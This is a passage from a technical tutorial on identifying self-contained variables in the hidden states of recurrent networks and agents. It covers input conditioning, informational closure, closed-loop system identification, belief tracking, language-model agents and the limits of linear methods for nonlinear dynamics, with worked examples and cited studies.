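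This correction covers one search at one scale. Trying ten scales, four model orders and three sizes of reduction gives 120 searches, and the best result among them will look better than it really is. Holding out a group of episodes from all these choices solves most of the problem, provided that the analyst uses the group only once. An analyst who returns to the search after a disappointing final test needs new episodes for the next final test.

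## Networks driven by inputs and agents acting on their surroundings

The search for self-contained variables has so far treated a network's inputs as noise. Inputs usually have their own regularities, and a hidden unit that only records something outside the network will show them too.

### A unit that copies its input

Suppose a network watches an object whose position, measured from its average, follows

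$$E(t+1) = 0.9\,E(t) + e(t+1)$$

where the noise has variance 0.19, so that $E$ has variance 1. One unit stores the latest position, $h(t+1) = E(t)$. Substituting the first rule into the second gives $h(t+1) = 0.9\,h(t) + e(t)$.

The unit's own past explains 81% of its variance. The other units have received the same positions and no later ones, so they cannot improve the forecast, and $F$ is zero. A search for variables with low $F$ and high self-prediction would rank this unit near the top, even though the factor 0.9 describes the object and the unit's present activation has no effect on its next one.

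Neuroscientists have the same difficulty. *BRAID* warns that modelers often leave out even easily measured inputs, such as sensory stimuli, and so confuse a brain area's own dynamics with those of its inputs. Schwartz, Mao and Hasse (2026), in *Continuous input drives motor cortical dynamics during reaching*, argue that earlier models made this mistake by treating the motor cortex as driving itself. They built networks that combined artificial connections with recorded firing rates, and found that episodic external input accounted for the shifts between patterns of activity.

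Recordings alone may not settle such a dispute. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, linear models fitted the data whether they placed the effect of context in the inputs or in the internal dynamics. The paper suggests perturbing the activity or the inputs to tell the two apart. With an artificial network, the analyst can at least record every input.

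### Conditioning on the environment

Barnett and Seth define dynamical dependence so that both forecasters also know the history of the environment $E$:

$$T(X \to Y\,|\,E) = H(Y_t\,|\,Y^{\text{past}}, E^{\text{past}}) - H(Y_t\,|\,X^{\text{past}}, E^{\text{past}})$$

Here $H$ is entropy, and in the Gaussian case $T$ is again half the log ratio of the two error variances.

Including the object's positions in both forecasts can remove a false dependence. Suppose two units record the object's position, each with independent noise of variance 0.5. Neither unit influences the other, but their combined records locate the object better than either record alone. Predicting the first unit from its own history gives an error variance of 0.859, and adding the second unit's history lowers it to 0.801, so $F = 0.07$. When both forecasts also use the object's positions, the only remaining error is the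 first unit's private noise, so the two error variances are equal and the dependence is zero.

Conditioning on the inputs can also reveal a real influence. Suppose a unit sums an unpredictable input of variance 1, a tenth of another unit's activation, which also has variance 1, and private noise of variance 0.01. If the input is treated as noise, knowing the other unit's activation lowers the error variance only from 1.02 to 1.01, and $F$ is 0.01. If the input is known, the error variance falls from 0.02 to 0.01, and $F$ is 0.69.

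The copying unit, however, also passes this test. Given the object's history, both forecasts are perfect and $F$ is undefined. If the unit has a little private noise, the two errors are equal and $F$ is zero, because the rest of the network adds nothing to the forecast.

Regressing $h(t+1)$ on $h(t)$ alone gives a coefficient of 0.9. Adding the input $E(t)$ changes the coefficient on $h(t)$ to 0 and gives $E(t)$ a coefficient of 1, which shows that the unit copies its input. An analyst should therefore report how well a variable predicts its own next value, both with and without conditioning on the inputs.

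For a state-space model, the analyst adds the recorded inputs to the equation for the latent state:

$$\hat z(t+1) = A\hat z(t) + Bu(t) + K\varepsilon(t)$$

Barnett and Seth worked out their linear recipe for the case without an environment and describe extending it to include one as straightforward. The extension is particularly simple when the network's activity does not affect its inputs. Both forecasters can then calculate and subtract the activity that the inputs produce, so the recipe for $F$ applies unchanged to what remains, with the same $A$, $C$, $K$ and $\Sigma$.

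In a noiseless network, conditioning on the inputs leaves $F$ undefined unless the analyst adds noise to the units, as before. The analyst can instead check whether $Y$ and the latest input determine the next $Y$. In a linear network with the rule $h(t+1) = Wh(t) + Bu(t)$, this holds if $LW = GL$, whatever $B$ is. The copying unit satisfies this condition with $G = 0$, so it is self-contained in the same trivial sense as white noise.

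### Non-trivial informational closure

Bertschinger and colleagues proposed a different comparison in 2006, which measures what the environment adds to a variable's forecast of itself. Chang, Biehl and colleagues (2019), in *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness*, write the information flow from the environment as

$$J = I(Y(t+1); E(t)\,|\,Y(t))$$

and call $Y$ informationally closed with respect to the environment if $J = 0$. A variable that has nothing to do with the environment is closed trivially. To exclude that case, they define *non-trivial informational closure*, or NTIC, as

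$$\text{NTIC} = I(Y(t+1);E(t)) - J = I(Y(t+1);Y(t)) - I(Y(t+1);Y(t)\,|\,E(t))$$

Non-trivial informational closure (NTIC) concerns the information a variable has about its own future that it shares with the environment. According to *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter* (2020), NTIC was originally proposed as something that might capture an abstract notion of modelling without requiring explicit representations in the system.

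For the copying unit, $I(Y(t+1);Y(t))$ is 0.83 nats. Once $E(t)$ is known, the unit's present value adds no information about its next value, so its NTIC is also 0.83 nats. But the unit is not closed, because its next value can be read from the object's current position, which includes the latest random movement that the unit has not yet copied.

Shifting one column of the table by one row changes this verdict. If each row pairs a position with the hidden state that results from observing it, then $Y(t) = E(t)$, so $J$ is zero, NTIC is still 0.83, and the copy counts as non-trivially closed. A paper that uses this measure should therefore report how the columns are aligned.

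If the object moves predictably, the copy is closed under either alignment. For example, suppose an object circles through eight positions, one per step, from a random start. A unit that copies its position has $J = 0$ and an NTIC of $\ln 8 = 2.08$ nats. An internal counter that keeps pace with the object without receiving input from it has the same values. Chang and colleagues call the first case passive adaptation and the second modelling, and acknowledge that both can have positive NTIC.

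*Autonomy* (2008) proposes the information between consecutive states of a system, given the history of the environment. This is the information-theoretic relative of G-autonomy, with the environment as the external variable. The measures give these values in nats, if the first two variables have a little private noise:

| Variable | Dependence on the network, given $E$ | NTIC | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
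| Copy of the randomly moving object | 0 | about 0.83 | about 0 |
| Unit with the same law but its own noise | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Copy of the circling object | 0 | 2.08 | 0 |
| Counter in step with the circling object | 0 | 2.08 | 0 |

Autonomy distinguishes the first two rows from each other, but no measure distinguishes the last two, the counter and the copy. The object's past positions predict the counter perfectly, so the counter's own past adds nothing to the prediction. Hiding the object would distinguish the two, because the copy would stop while the counter continued.

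Noisy observations make it easier to tell modelling from copying. Chang and colleagues argue that if an environment is more predictable than the observations of it, a process can reach a higher NTIC by modelling the environment than by copying the observations. For example, if each observation of the randomly moving object has an error of variance 0.5, a unit that copies the observations has an NTIC of 0.22 nats. A unit that uses the best linear combination of each observation and its own previous estimate reaches 0.51 nats.

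### When the agent's actions change its inputs

A random fluctuation in an agent's hidden state can change its action, which in turn can affect later inputs. An analyst may mistake the fluctuation's trace in those inputs for an effect of the inputs.

Suppose a unit keeps 0.9 of its activation at each step, receives fresh noise and ignores the network's inputs. Its variance is 1. The agent's action equals the unit's activation, and the next observation equals the action plus an independent disturbance of variance 1. The covariance between the observation and the unit's next value is 0.9, and the observation's variance is 2. Regressing the unit's next value on the observation therefore gives a coefficient of 0.45, although the observation has no effect on the unit.

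Adding the unit's present activation to the regression solves the problem here, giving coefficients of 0.9 for the unit and 0 for the observation. This works because the unit's activation contains everything that persists in the example. It also requires the disturbance, because without it the observation would equal the activation, and any two coefficients that add up to 0.9 would fit the data.

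Subspace identification is more prone to this problem because it forecasts several steps at once. To remove the effect of the inputs, the standard method regresses the whole block of future activity on the whole block of future inputs. The regression can then use an observation to explain earlier activity that may have caused it, which creates a bias that more data do not remove. *Regression techniques for subspace-based black-box state-space system identification* (2013) justifies the standard least-squares step only under open-loop conditions, where there is no such feedback.

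Engineers have studied this problem for decades, because they often cannot switch off the controller of an unstable machine to collect data. Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, sort the classical solutions into three families:

- **Direct methods** ignore the feedback and fit the system together with a model of its noise, as in the regression that included the unit's own activation. For linear systems they converge to the right answer if the noise model is accurate, which it often is not.
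- **Indirect methods** use a known controller and an external signal added to the input. They estimate how the whole loop responds to that signal and work out the system from the response. In the linear case this succeeds even with a wrong noise model.
- **Joint input-output methods** model the system and the controller together as one process driven by white noise. They are largely confined to linear systems, and in theory their variance has no upper bound when the noise is small.

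For an agent, the network is the system to be modelled and the environment acts as the controller. The weakness of the joint methods matters more here than for most machines, because a trained network often has no noise.

Subspace methods also have a closed-loop version that writes the latent state's update in terms of past inputs and outputs instead of past noise, which replaces $A$ with $A - KC$. *Linear Parameter-Varying Subspace Identification* (2020) uses this form and requires only that each input be uncorrelated with noise in the same and later steps. An agent's observations, treated as inputs, can meet this requirement if the analyst gives each one the same time index as the hidden state it helps produce, because it depends only on activity from earlier steps.

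The analyst of a trained agent can also break the loop, which few engineers can do with a running machine. For example, the analyst can record the observations from one episode and feed them to a copy of the network that starts from a different hidden state. The copy still computes actions, but they have no effect on its inputs. In a noiseless network, starting from the original hidden state would only reproduce the original activity. Random inputs also break the loop and reach more directions of the hidden state, but they may push the network into a regime that it never enters in use. A milder option is to keep the loop intact and add a small random disturbance to each observation, which provides the external signal that indirect methods need.

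Breaking the loop between an agent and its surroundings changes what the fitted law describes. Suppose the second variable in the two-unit network from earlier sections is now the position of an object that the agent pushes. When the object's positions are replayed, the remaining unit keeps 0.8 of its activation at each step. In the live loop, the decay factors are 0.9 and 0.6, and both depend on the network and the object together. The variable with the factor 0.9 is $2x_1 + x_2$, twice the unit's activation plus the object's position.

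An analyst can find such variables by recording the environment alongside the hidden state and treating the two as one system. Any randomness in the environment is then the only outside input left that could cause bias. A variable that spans the agent and its surroundings may be the right result for explaining the agent's behaviour, but replay is more informative for explaining what the network computes.

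The live loop also complicates conditioning on the environment. An agent's hidden state affects its surroundings through its actions, so a forecaster who knows the environment's history can infer some of that state. A low conditional dependence may then mean that the agent's actions have revealed the missing detail.

### What agents' hidden states track

An agent that sees only part of its environment must infer the rest from memory. The ideal summary of its past observations and actions is the *belief*, the probability of each state of the environment given that history. Bayes' rule gives the next belief from the current belief, the action and the new observation, so the agent can choose actions optimally from the belief alone.

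A belief is also a natural candidate for a self-contained variable. The probability of each next observation depends on the past only through the belief and the action. If the action depends only on the belief, knowing the full hidden state cannot improve a forecast of the next belief.

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Belief states of POMDPs and internal states of recurrent RL agents*, tested whether recurrent networks learn such a summary without being explicitly trained to. They trained five types of network, including the GRU, to estimate the future reward of each action. In one task, the first observation shows whether a treasure lies up or down at the junction at the end of a corridor of length 50. The agent has to remember this until it reaches the junction.

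During training, the estimated mutual information between the hidden state and the true belief rose along with the reward, and the correlation between the two was 0.82. No network with less than 5 bits of mutual information reached the maximum reward. The same pattern appeared when 30% of moves went in a random direction. When the researchers added variables irrelevant to the task, the hidden state's information about them fell during training.

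The correlation arises partly because good agents move around more. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the beliefs, and an agent that gets stuck near the start encounters only a few different beliefs. A good agent passes through the whole corridor, where 50 equally frequent positions alone would give an entropy of 5.6 bits. The result for irrelevant variables is harder to explain this way. Even so, finding information about a belief in the hidden state doesn't show that the hidden state updates the belief by a law of its own.

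Bayes' rule is nonlinear, which seems to rule out a linear description. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, show that the nonlinearity can disappear when one works with logarithms. Let $w$ contain the logarithm of each state's probability, up to a shared constant. The exact update is

$$w(t) = \log\big(T\exp(w(t-1))\big) + \ell(t)$$

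where $T$ contains the transition probabilities and $\ell(t)$ the log-likelihood of the new observation under each state. If the environment moves deterministically and no two states lead to the same one, $T$ is a permutation matrix $P$, which only reorders entries. The logarithm and the exponential then cancel, leaving $w(t) = Pw(t-1) + \ell(t)$.

Suppose an object alternates between two places and a sensor indicates the correct place 90% of the time. At each step, the log-odds that the object is in the first place change sign, because the object moves, and then shift by $\ln 9 = 2.20$ towards the place the sensor indicates. If the sensor indicates the first place, then the second, then the first again, the log-odds go from 0 to 2.20, −4.39 and 6.59. The last value corresponds to a 99.86% probability that the object is in the first place. The update is linear, with an eigenvalue of −1.

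Real environments are rarely so predictable. Zhao and colleagues therefore let the transitions deviate from the deterministic pattern with a small probability proportional to $\varepsilon$, and use a filter that gradually forgets:

$$w(t) = (1-\delta)\,Pw(t-1) + \delta\,\ell(t)$$

If $\delta$ shrinks with $\varepsilon$ at the right rate, the long-run probability of naming the wrong state falls at least as fast as $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, up to a constant. The best possible nonlinear filter has the same rate. The proof assumes, among other things, that the observations eventually distinguish any two recurring states. In simulations with two states, suitable choices of $\delta$ made the error vanish as predicted. When $\delta$ was too small, the filter was too slow to follow the irregular jumps.

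Each action $a$ changes the environment differently, so the filter needs a separate matrix $P(a)$ for each one. Suppose an agent chooses at random between leaving the object in place and moving it to the other place. The log-odds keep their sign when the object stays and flip it when the object moves. A single linear model fitted to all the steps would average the coefficients +1 and −1 to zero, wrongly implying that the network retains nothing from one step to the next. *Linear Parameter-Varying Subspace Identification* deals with linear models whose matrices change with a measured signal, which could be the agent's action.

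Zhao and colleagues also trained agents on a ring of 12 positions. The agent sees only which of four beacons is strongest, and it sometimes slips or overshoots when it moves. With the linear filter as a fixed memory, agents quickly learned to collect high rewards. The exact log-belief did worse in raw form because its entries drifted further and further below zero, but it gave the best results when converted to probabilities. That drift would also violate the stationarity that linear fits assume.

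A standard linear memory trained from scratch needed 256 dimensions to match a 12-dimensional trainable version of the filter, and even then it earned less reward than the fixed filter. These experiments show that a linear memory can be enough in nearly deterministic environments, but not that trained networks learn this filter. An analyst could check whether a network has learned it by fitting the hidden state with $\ell(t)$ as the input instead of the raw observation, since the update is linear only in $\ell(t)$.

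### Two coordinates for 297,915 learners

*Reproducible macroscopic dynamics in a closed-loop human-AI learning system* (August 2026) tests a macroscopic variable on logs of 297,915 people using an adaptive tutoring platform, far more data than the experiments with agents used. The variable has two coordinates. The first measures whether a learner's recent answers were better or worse than expected for those questions. The second measures how well the learner's recent activity addressed topics they had done badly on.

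The researchers defined both coordinates from the meaning of the events before fitting any model, rather than discovering them in the network. They also used the coordinates as extra training targets for the recurrent network, which makes it less surprising that the hidden state contains them. However, networks trained without those targets still contained much of the same information in a linearly readable form.

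On held-out data from 56,195 learners, a two-number summary of the hidden state kept 90.8% of the full hidden state's score on a composite of descriptive measures. The composite overstates how well the summary did, because the summary captured changes in the coordinates clearly less well than the full hidden state (a correlation of 0.565 against 0.717). After everything the summary could predict was removed from the hidden state, the remainder still kept 80.2% of the score for these changes. The detail left out of the summary therefore mattered most for the dynamics, which a self-contained variable should capture without that detail.

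In a control experiment that is also relevant to belief tracking, the researchers trained a network on histories with the events in random order and tested it on properly ordered ones. Its estimates of the two coordinates still correlated with the true values at 0.795 and 0.944, but its estimated changes correlated with the real ones at −0.419, so it tended to update the coordinates in the wrong direction. Decoding a variable from a hidden state is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned the law governing how that variable changes.

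Averages over past events can also appear to follow a law because of how they are built. Both coordinates have a ten-day memory, so they tend to relax regardless of what the learner does. In two separate groups of learners, the real pattern of change still differed from the pattern in artificial data that kept this tendency but scrambled the new contributions.

Four of the five authors work at the research institute of a Chinese technology company, and the data come from a single platform. The "closed loop" in the title is between the learners and the platform. The recurrent network only predicts their logs and never acts, so its fluctuations cannot affect its later inputs. The study therefore provides good evidence about compressing a predictor's hidden state, but little about agents.

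### Agents built on language models

Many current agents use a language model whose input is a growing text, the *context*, containing its instructions, its own earlier output and the results of its actions. A model built only from attention layers has no fixed-size hidden state that passes from one step to the next. Its memory is the context, and its layers use stored activations for every token in it. Two contexts can produce the same activations at their last token in some layer and still lead to different continuations, because the model also uses the activations of earlier tokens when it processes later ones.

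The definition of a self-contained variable still applies here because it refers to the full history of the activity, but a fitted model of fixed order can miss older information that the agent still needs. For example, if an agent read a password 3,000 tokens ago and needs it now, a window of the past ten tokens will not contain it, and a small latent state will probably have lost it. The password then appears not to matter until the agent uses it.

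The analyst also has to decide what counts as a step. Taking one row per token from a fixed layer gives plenty of data, but it mixes tokens the model wrote with tokens from a web page or a program's output. Each token the model writes is an action that immediately becomes an input, so the loop closes at every such token. Picking tokens at random from the model's predicted probabilities helps in the same way as the external signal that engineers add to a loop. This help disappears if the model always picks the most probable token.

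Using one row per turn, for example at the last token before each action, makes the rows easier to compare but leaves far fewer of them. For a layer with 4,096 activations and a window of ten turns, the regression would need at least 1,322 runs of 50 turns each. The activations therefore have to be reduced to fewer dimensions first, which carries the risks described earlier.

Neither choice makes the activity stationary. Suppose one component of an attention layer averages some quantity equally over all tokens so far. Its running average follows

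$$m(t) = \Big(1 - \frac1t\Big)m(t-1) + \frac1t\,v(t)$$

where $v(t)$ is the new token's contribution. The average keeps 90% of its value at the tenth token and 99.9% at the thousandth. No single matrix $A$ describes both, although the component does the same thing throughout. Fitting early and late stretches of the context separately would reveal such a change, and the analyst could then use the token's position as a signal that the matrices depend on.

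Long runs can also change abruptly, because some agent programs replace older parts of the context with a summary when it becomes too long. Whatever the summary omits can no longer affect the model, unless it survives in files or elsewhere in the environment. It is safest to treat each replacement as the start of a new episode, so that no window of past activity spans it.

Conditioning on the inputs needs the same care as in a noiseless recurrent network. With frozen weights, the complete context determines every activation, apart from rounding differences in the hardware. A forecaster who knows all the text therefore needs no activations, and the conditional dependence is undefined. The useful comparison gives both forecasters only the newest tokens of the text and tests whether the past of the macroscopic variable predicts as well as the past of the full activity.

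## Nonlinear dynamics and the errors a linear test makes

Every value of $F$ so far comes from comparing linear forecasts, but most recurrent networks follow nonlinear rules. A linear comparison can therefore falsely indicate a dependence or miss a real one.

### A false alarm

Take a unit that follows

$$y(t+1) = \tanh(3\,y(t)) + e(t+1)$$

where the noise $e$ has variance 0.25. A second unit holds $s(t) = \tanh(3\,y(t))$. Anyone who knows $y(t)$ can work out $s(t)$, so the second unit carries no extra information and $y$ is self-contained.

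A linear test gives the opposite result. The best linear forecast of $y$ from its whole history has an error variance of about 0.335. Adding the second unit lowers this to 0.25, because $y(t+1)$ is $s(t)$ plus noise. So $F = 0.29$, as much as a real coupling of $b = 0.58$ would produce in the earlier two-variable example. A longer recording only makes this false positive more statistically significant.

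The second unit improves the forecast because it has already applied the nonlinear function that a linear forecaster can't apply. If we take $s$ as the macroscopic variable instead, $F$ falls below 0.01. Yet $y$ and $s$ determine each other exactly, so both are self-contained, and transfer entropy is the same for both. $F$ stays the same only under linear changes of coordinates, so its value can depend on whether the analyst records a unit before or after its squashing function.

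### A miss

Now let two units $x_1$ and $x_2$ each take the value +1 or −1 at random at every step, and let a third unit follow

$$y(t+1) = x_1(t)\,x_2(t) + e(t+1)$$

with noise of variance 1. The covariance of $y(t+1)$ with $x_1(t)$ is the average of $x_1^2x_2$, which is zero, and the same is true of $x_2$. Linear forecasts with and without the two units both have an error variance of 2, so $F$ is exactly zero. A forecaster who multiplies the two activations gets the error variance down to 1. The true transfer entropy is 0.34 nats, or about half a bit per step.

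Products like this are common in trained networks. A GRU multiplies its activations by gates that depend on the hidden state, so one unit can determine whether another has any effect. If the gate is open half the time and the gated signal averages zero, a linear test detects at most half the effect.

A linear test can make both errors on the same data. In *Non-parametric Causal Discovery for EU Allowances Returns Through the Information Imbalance* (2025), a linear Granger test on a simulated dataset missed a nonlinear influence on the target and detected a nonexistent influence from another variable. The false detection arose because the variables had common drivers. The paper's method, which does not assume linearity, got both cases right.

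### What Wold's theorem guarantees

The usual defence of linear models is Wold's theorem. As *Detecting Nonlinearity in Data with Long Coherence Times* explains, the theorem covers any stationary process with mean zero, whether a linear or a nonlinear rule produced it. The process can always be written as

$$X(t) = D(t) + \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} B_k\,\varepsilon(t-k)$$

where past values predict $D$ perfectly by a linear formula, and the innovations $\varepsilon$ are uncorrelated from step to step. An agent repeating one loop exactly would have only the $D$ part. If $D$ is zero and some technical conditions hold, the process also has an autoregressive form, possibly with infinitely many past steps. A GRU's activity can therefore have a valid linear representation even though the GRU itself is nonlinear.

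The theorem does not guarantee a short model. For the tanh unit, whose true rule uses one past value, the best linear forecast uses infinitely many, with weights of roughly 0.57, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.04 on the latest four. Its error variance is still a third higher than the true rule's.

Wold's theorem also doesn't guarantee that the innovations are independent. In the product example, no linear method can distinguish $y$ from white noise, so its Wold representation is just $y(t) = \varepsilon(t)$. This representation is correct, but it omits the unit's nonlinear dynamics.

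The most serious gap for the search described earlier is that the theorem does not cover coarse variables. The self-contained variable may be an angle, a parity or a product, and a search over weighted sums cannot return any of these. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2017), in *Solved problems and remaining challenges for Granger causality analysis in neuroscience*, state the assumption more modestly, saying that a linear stochastic model should describe the process with reasonably few parameters. They list linearity among the remaining challenges.

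### Several fixed points

A *fixed point* is a hidden state that the update rule leaves unchanged while the input is constant. Without noise, the tanh unit has fixed points at 0, 0.995 and −0.995. Near a fixed point, each step multiplies a small disturbance by roughly the slope of the rule there. At 0 the slope is 3, so small disturbances triple at each step. At the outer two points it is 0.03, so they almost vanish after one step. The unit can therefore store one bit as the sign of its activation.

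A linear model fitted to the noisy unit's whole recording finds a slow mode that keeps about 93.5% of its value at each step. That number mostly reflects how rarely the noise pushes the unit from one side to the other, and it doesn't describe either kind of fixed point. It's a real property of the activity and useful for some purposes, but an analyst who read it as the unit's decay factor would badly mispredict how the unit responds to a nudge.

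In 2013, David Sussillo and Omri Barak proposed looking for the fixed points directly. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, describe the procedure. The analyst holds the input at a value $u^*$, starts from hidden states that the trained network visits, and adjusts each one to minimise

$$\|h - f(h, u^*)\|^2$$

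A value of zero means a fixed point, and a very small value means a *slow point*, where the hidden state barely moves. Around each such point $h^*$, the analyst then approximates the network by

$$h(t+1) - h^* \approx J\,(h(t) - h^*) + J_u\,(u(t) - u^*)$$

The *Jacobian* $J$ contains the derivative of each unit's next activation with respect to each unit's current activation, and $J_u$ contains the derivatives with respect to the inputs. Both matrices can be computed from the network's weights without regression.

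The Hartman–Grobman theorem justifies this linear approximation near a fixed point if no eigenvalue of $J$ has magnitude exactly 1. The linear and nonlinear dynamics then have the same qualitative shape in some neighbourhood of the point, though the theorem does not give its size. Linearizing around fixed points became a standard tool. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* reports that earlier work found much the same arrangement of fixed points in plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs across many tasks.

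Smith and colleagues trained a GRU with 100 units on a three-bit memory task, in which it had to output the latest nonzero signal from each of three channels. Under the training method described below, the network formed eight fixed points, matching the number of three-bit combinations. Without inputs, a linear model has either one isolated fixed point or a subspace of them. To hold the three values, it would need a subspace that let it hold any other values too, and it would not pull a slightly wrong value back to +1 or −1.

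### Line attractors and rings

A *line attractor* is a continuous row of fixed points. The network can rest anywhere along it, which makes it suitable for keeping a running total. Linear models handle this structure well, because it needs only one eigenvalue of 1, with the others smaller. (A total of random inputs does wander without limit, so the activity isn't stationary over long periods.)

Problems arise when the line depends on context. Smith and colleagues trained a network of 128 units to add up one of two noisy input streams, and a constant extra input indicated which one. In each context, one eigenvalue was 1 and the modes for the others decayed quickly. The left eigenvector for that eigenvalue, called the *selection vector* in the literature on this task, aligned strongly with the relevant input and was nearly orthogonal to the irrelevant one.

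As shown earlier, left eigenvectors are the self-contained variables of scale 1, so the network has a different one in each context. A single linear fit to both contexts would give each stream a weight of about one half and so describe a network that averages the streams, which the real network never does.

Linear dynamics also cannot produce a *limit cycle*, a closed loop of a particular size that activity returns to after leaving it. They can circle forever if a pair of eigenvalues has magnitude exactly 1, but then loops of every size are possible and the starting state determines which one occurs. Noise can make even a steady oscillation look as if it is dying out. Suppose activity stays exactly on a circle, but its phase jitters by 0.3 radians at each step. The autocovariance then shrinks by 4.4% per step, so a linear fit gives a decaying spiral.

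Huang, Singh and Rajan (2024), in *Learning Dynamics and Geometry in Recurrent Neural Controllers*, trained recurrent agents with 64 units to balance a pendulum upright. When the agents could observe the pendulum's angle but not its speed, training shaped their activity into a ring that represented the angle. The ring had a stable fixed point close to the upright position and an unstable one for the pendulum hanging down, the reverse of the physical pendulum. Over five training runs, agents earned more reward as the stable point moved closer to its final position. A single linear model of this ring must average a region where disturbances shrink with one where they grow. It also needs two dimensions to represent one angle, and more tightly curved codes need more dimensions.

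### Orbits that exist only with noise

Looking for fixed points can also mislead, because a network that imitates switching between discrete states need not have a fixed point for each one. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* trained plain recurrent networks to turn random noise inputs into sequences with the same statistics as a *hidden Markov model*. This model jumps at random between a few discrete states and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on the current state.

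It had only one. Without input, activity from any starting point that the researchers tried converged to the same fixed point. With noise, it travelled around closed orbits in one direction. The researchers divided the orbits according to how long the network's preferred output symbol lasted from a given hidden state:

| Region | Steps until the preferred symbol changes | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
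| Clusters | More than 8 | Disturbances shrink; noise decides when the activity leaves |
| Kick-zones | 2 to 8 | A few unstable directions push the activity onwards |
| Transitions | Fewer than 2 | Fast and almost deterministic |

In the network trained on two states, two groups of three units triggered the jumps. Silencing them trapped the network's activity in its current cluster, and doubling their activity made the network overshoot the next cluster. About 70 other units, in two competing populations, added up the noise that set off these triggers. Cutting off the noise to those populations also stopped the jumps. These interventions support the mechanism better than a description of trajectories alone would.

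The orbits grew in proportion to the variance of the noise, which shows that the network is nonlinear. In a linear network they would grow in proportion to the standard deviation, so quadrupling the variance would only double their size. Linearising this network at its only fixed point would describe how activity dies out without noise, which never happens when the network is in use. A linear fit to the noisy recording would describe the activity that does occur in use, but it would blend the stable clusters with the unstable kick-zones.

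### Linearising around many points

Using several fixed points requires a rule for choosing which one to apply at a given moment. The standard rule is to choose the nearest, but this is a guess. Errors can also build up slowly over a long simulation. When Smith and colleagues ran the linearised dynamics forward for many steps, the trajectories diverged from the real ones, so they had to evaluate the standard method one step at a time, resetting it to the true hidden state after each forecast.

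Their alternative, the Jacobian switching model, adds a second network that is trained alongside the recurrent one. For every hidden state, this network outputs a point to linearise around. The training loss penalises points that are not close to a fixed point and linearised trajectories that stray from the real one. In both of their artificial tasks, the model simulated whole trajectories with less error than the standard method made on single steps.

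However, the method changes the network it is meant to explain, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to understand an existing agent. In the three-bit task, the jointly trained GRU had a different arrangement of fixed points from an ordinary one, even when Smith and colleagues started from an ordinary GRU's trained weights. In the two-stream task, the solution hardly changed. The model also has no noise term, so $F$ diverges unless the analyst adds noise.

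Sometimes the extra flexibility is unnecessary. Smith and colleagues used their system as part of a model of recordings from 202 neurons in a monkey making reaching movements under 108 conditions. The model could have used a different matrix at every step, but it used the same eigenvalues and eigenvectors throughout. The training favours simple linear descriptions, so this doesn't prove that the brain activity was linear, but it does show that one linear rule with different starting states can cover a wide range of behaviour.

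### Several matrices instead of one

A *switching linear model* has a short list of transition matrices and a discrete variable that selects one at each step. It suits a network with a few distinct regimes, but the analyst has to choose how many, and the whole network must be in the same regime at any moment.

Yezerets, Mudrik and Charles (2025), in *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity*, relax both restrictions. Their model mixes a fixed set of matrices in new proportions at every step:

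$$A(t) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} c_m(t)\,A_m$$

This allows gradual changes and several processes running at once. In recordings from the worm *C. elegans*, the models explained between 70% and 87% of the variance in each worm's activity.

These percentages measure reconstruction, not forecasting accuracy, because the method estimates the proportions $c_m(t)$ from a recording that includes the step it is explaining. Yezerets and colleagues used ten matrices and ten latent dimensions. With that many matrices, freely chosen proportions could generally fit any next state exactly. They prevent this with a penalty that keeps most proportions at zero, and they describe the results as sensitive to its strength. To test whether a variable is self-contained, an analyst would also need a rule that predicts the proportions from past activity.

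Self-containment is harder to achieve when the matrix changes between regimes. The same weights $L$ must satisfy $LA_k = G_kL$ in every regime $k$, and $Y$ or the known inputs must be enough to predict the regime. If the switches depend on the other units, forecasting $Y$ still requires their activity, even when $L$ satisfies the equation in every regime.

Some recurrent layers make part of this easier. In Mamba and similar designs, the update is linear in the hidden state once the input is known:

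$$h(t+1) = A(u(t))\,h(t) + B(u(t))\,u(t)$$

The analyst can compute $A(u)$ from the weights and the input without fitting. But the matrix changes from step to step, and a single fitted matrix would average over those changes. In Mamba, $A(u)$ is diagonal, so each entry of the hidden state is self-contained given the layer's inputs. This is true by design, so it isn't evidence of what the network learned. The interesting dependencies pass through the inputs, which in a stack of layers come from the layer below.

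### Adding variables until the dynamics are linear

*Koopman methods* keep the linear model but apply it to nonlinear functions of the activity. Suppose two units follow

$$x(t+1) = 0.9\,x(t), \qquad y(t+1) = 0.5\,y(t) + x(t)^2$$

No linear rule for $x$ and $y$ is exact. Adding the variable $q = x^2$ makes the system linear, because $q(t+1) = 0.81\,q(t)$ and $y(t+1) = 0.5\,y(t) + q(t)$. Applying the methods from earlier sections to this enlarged system shows that $y - 3.23\,x^2$ is self-contained and halves at every step. A search over weighted sums of $x$ and $y$ would have missed this variable.

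In *Linearizing and Forecasting*, Di Antonio, Gili and colleagues (2026) used a larger system of the same type, with 15 variables that become exactly linear once five squares are added. They trained a recurrent network of 500 linear units to reproduce the 15 variables without giving it the squares. The network recovered the expected 20 modes, and the other 480 contributed almost nothing. Past values can partly replace missing nonlinear variables, which is also why a linear model with a longer memory often does better on nonlinear data.

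A nonlinear system with a limit cycle can have exactly linear dynamics in new variables. Liu, Ozay and Sontag (2023), in *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets*, give a two-dimensional example in which every trajectory except the one resting at the origin approaches the unit circle. Away from the origin, the position can be described without losing information by the cosine and sine of its angle and by $1/\rho^2 - 1$, where $\rho$ is its distance from the origin. The cosine and sine rotate at a constant rate, and the third variable decays exponentially.

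Systems with several attractors are harder to describe linearly. Liu and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, any continuous translation of such a system into finitely many linear variables gives the same values to all the sets that trajectories approach in the long run. For example, if a network stores one bit by settling at −1 or 1 depending on where it started, such a description cannot distinguish the two outcomes and so loses the bit. Discontinuous translations can avoid this problem, and there is a known smooth exception that does not meet the theorem's conditions.

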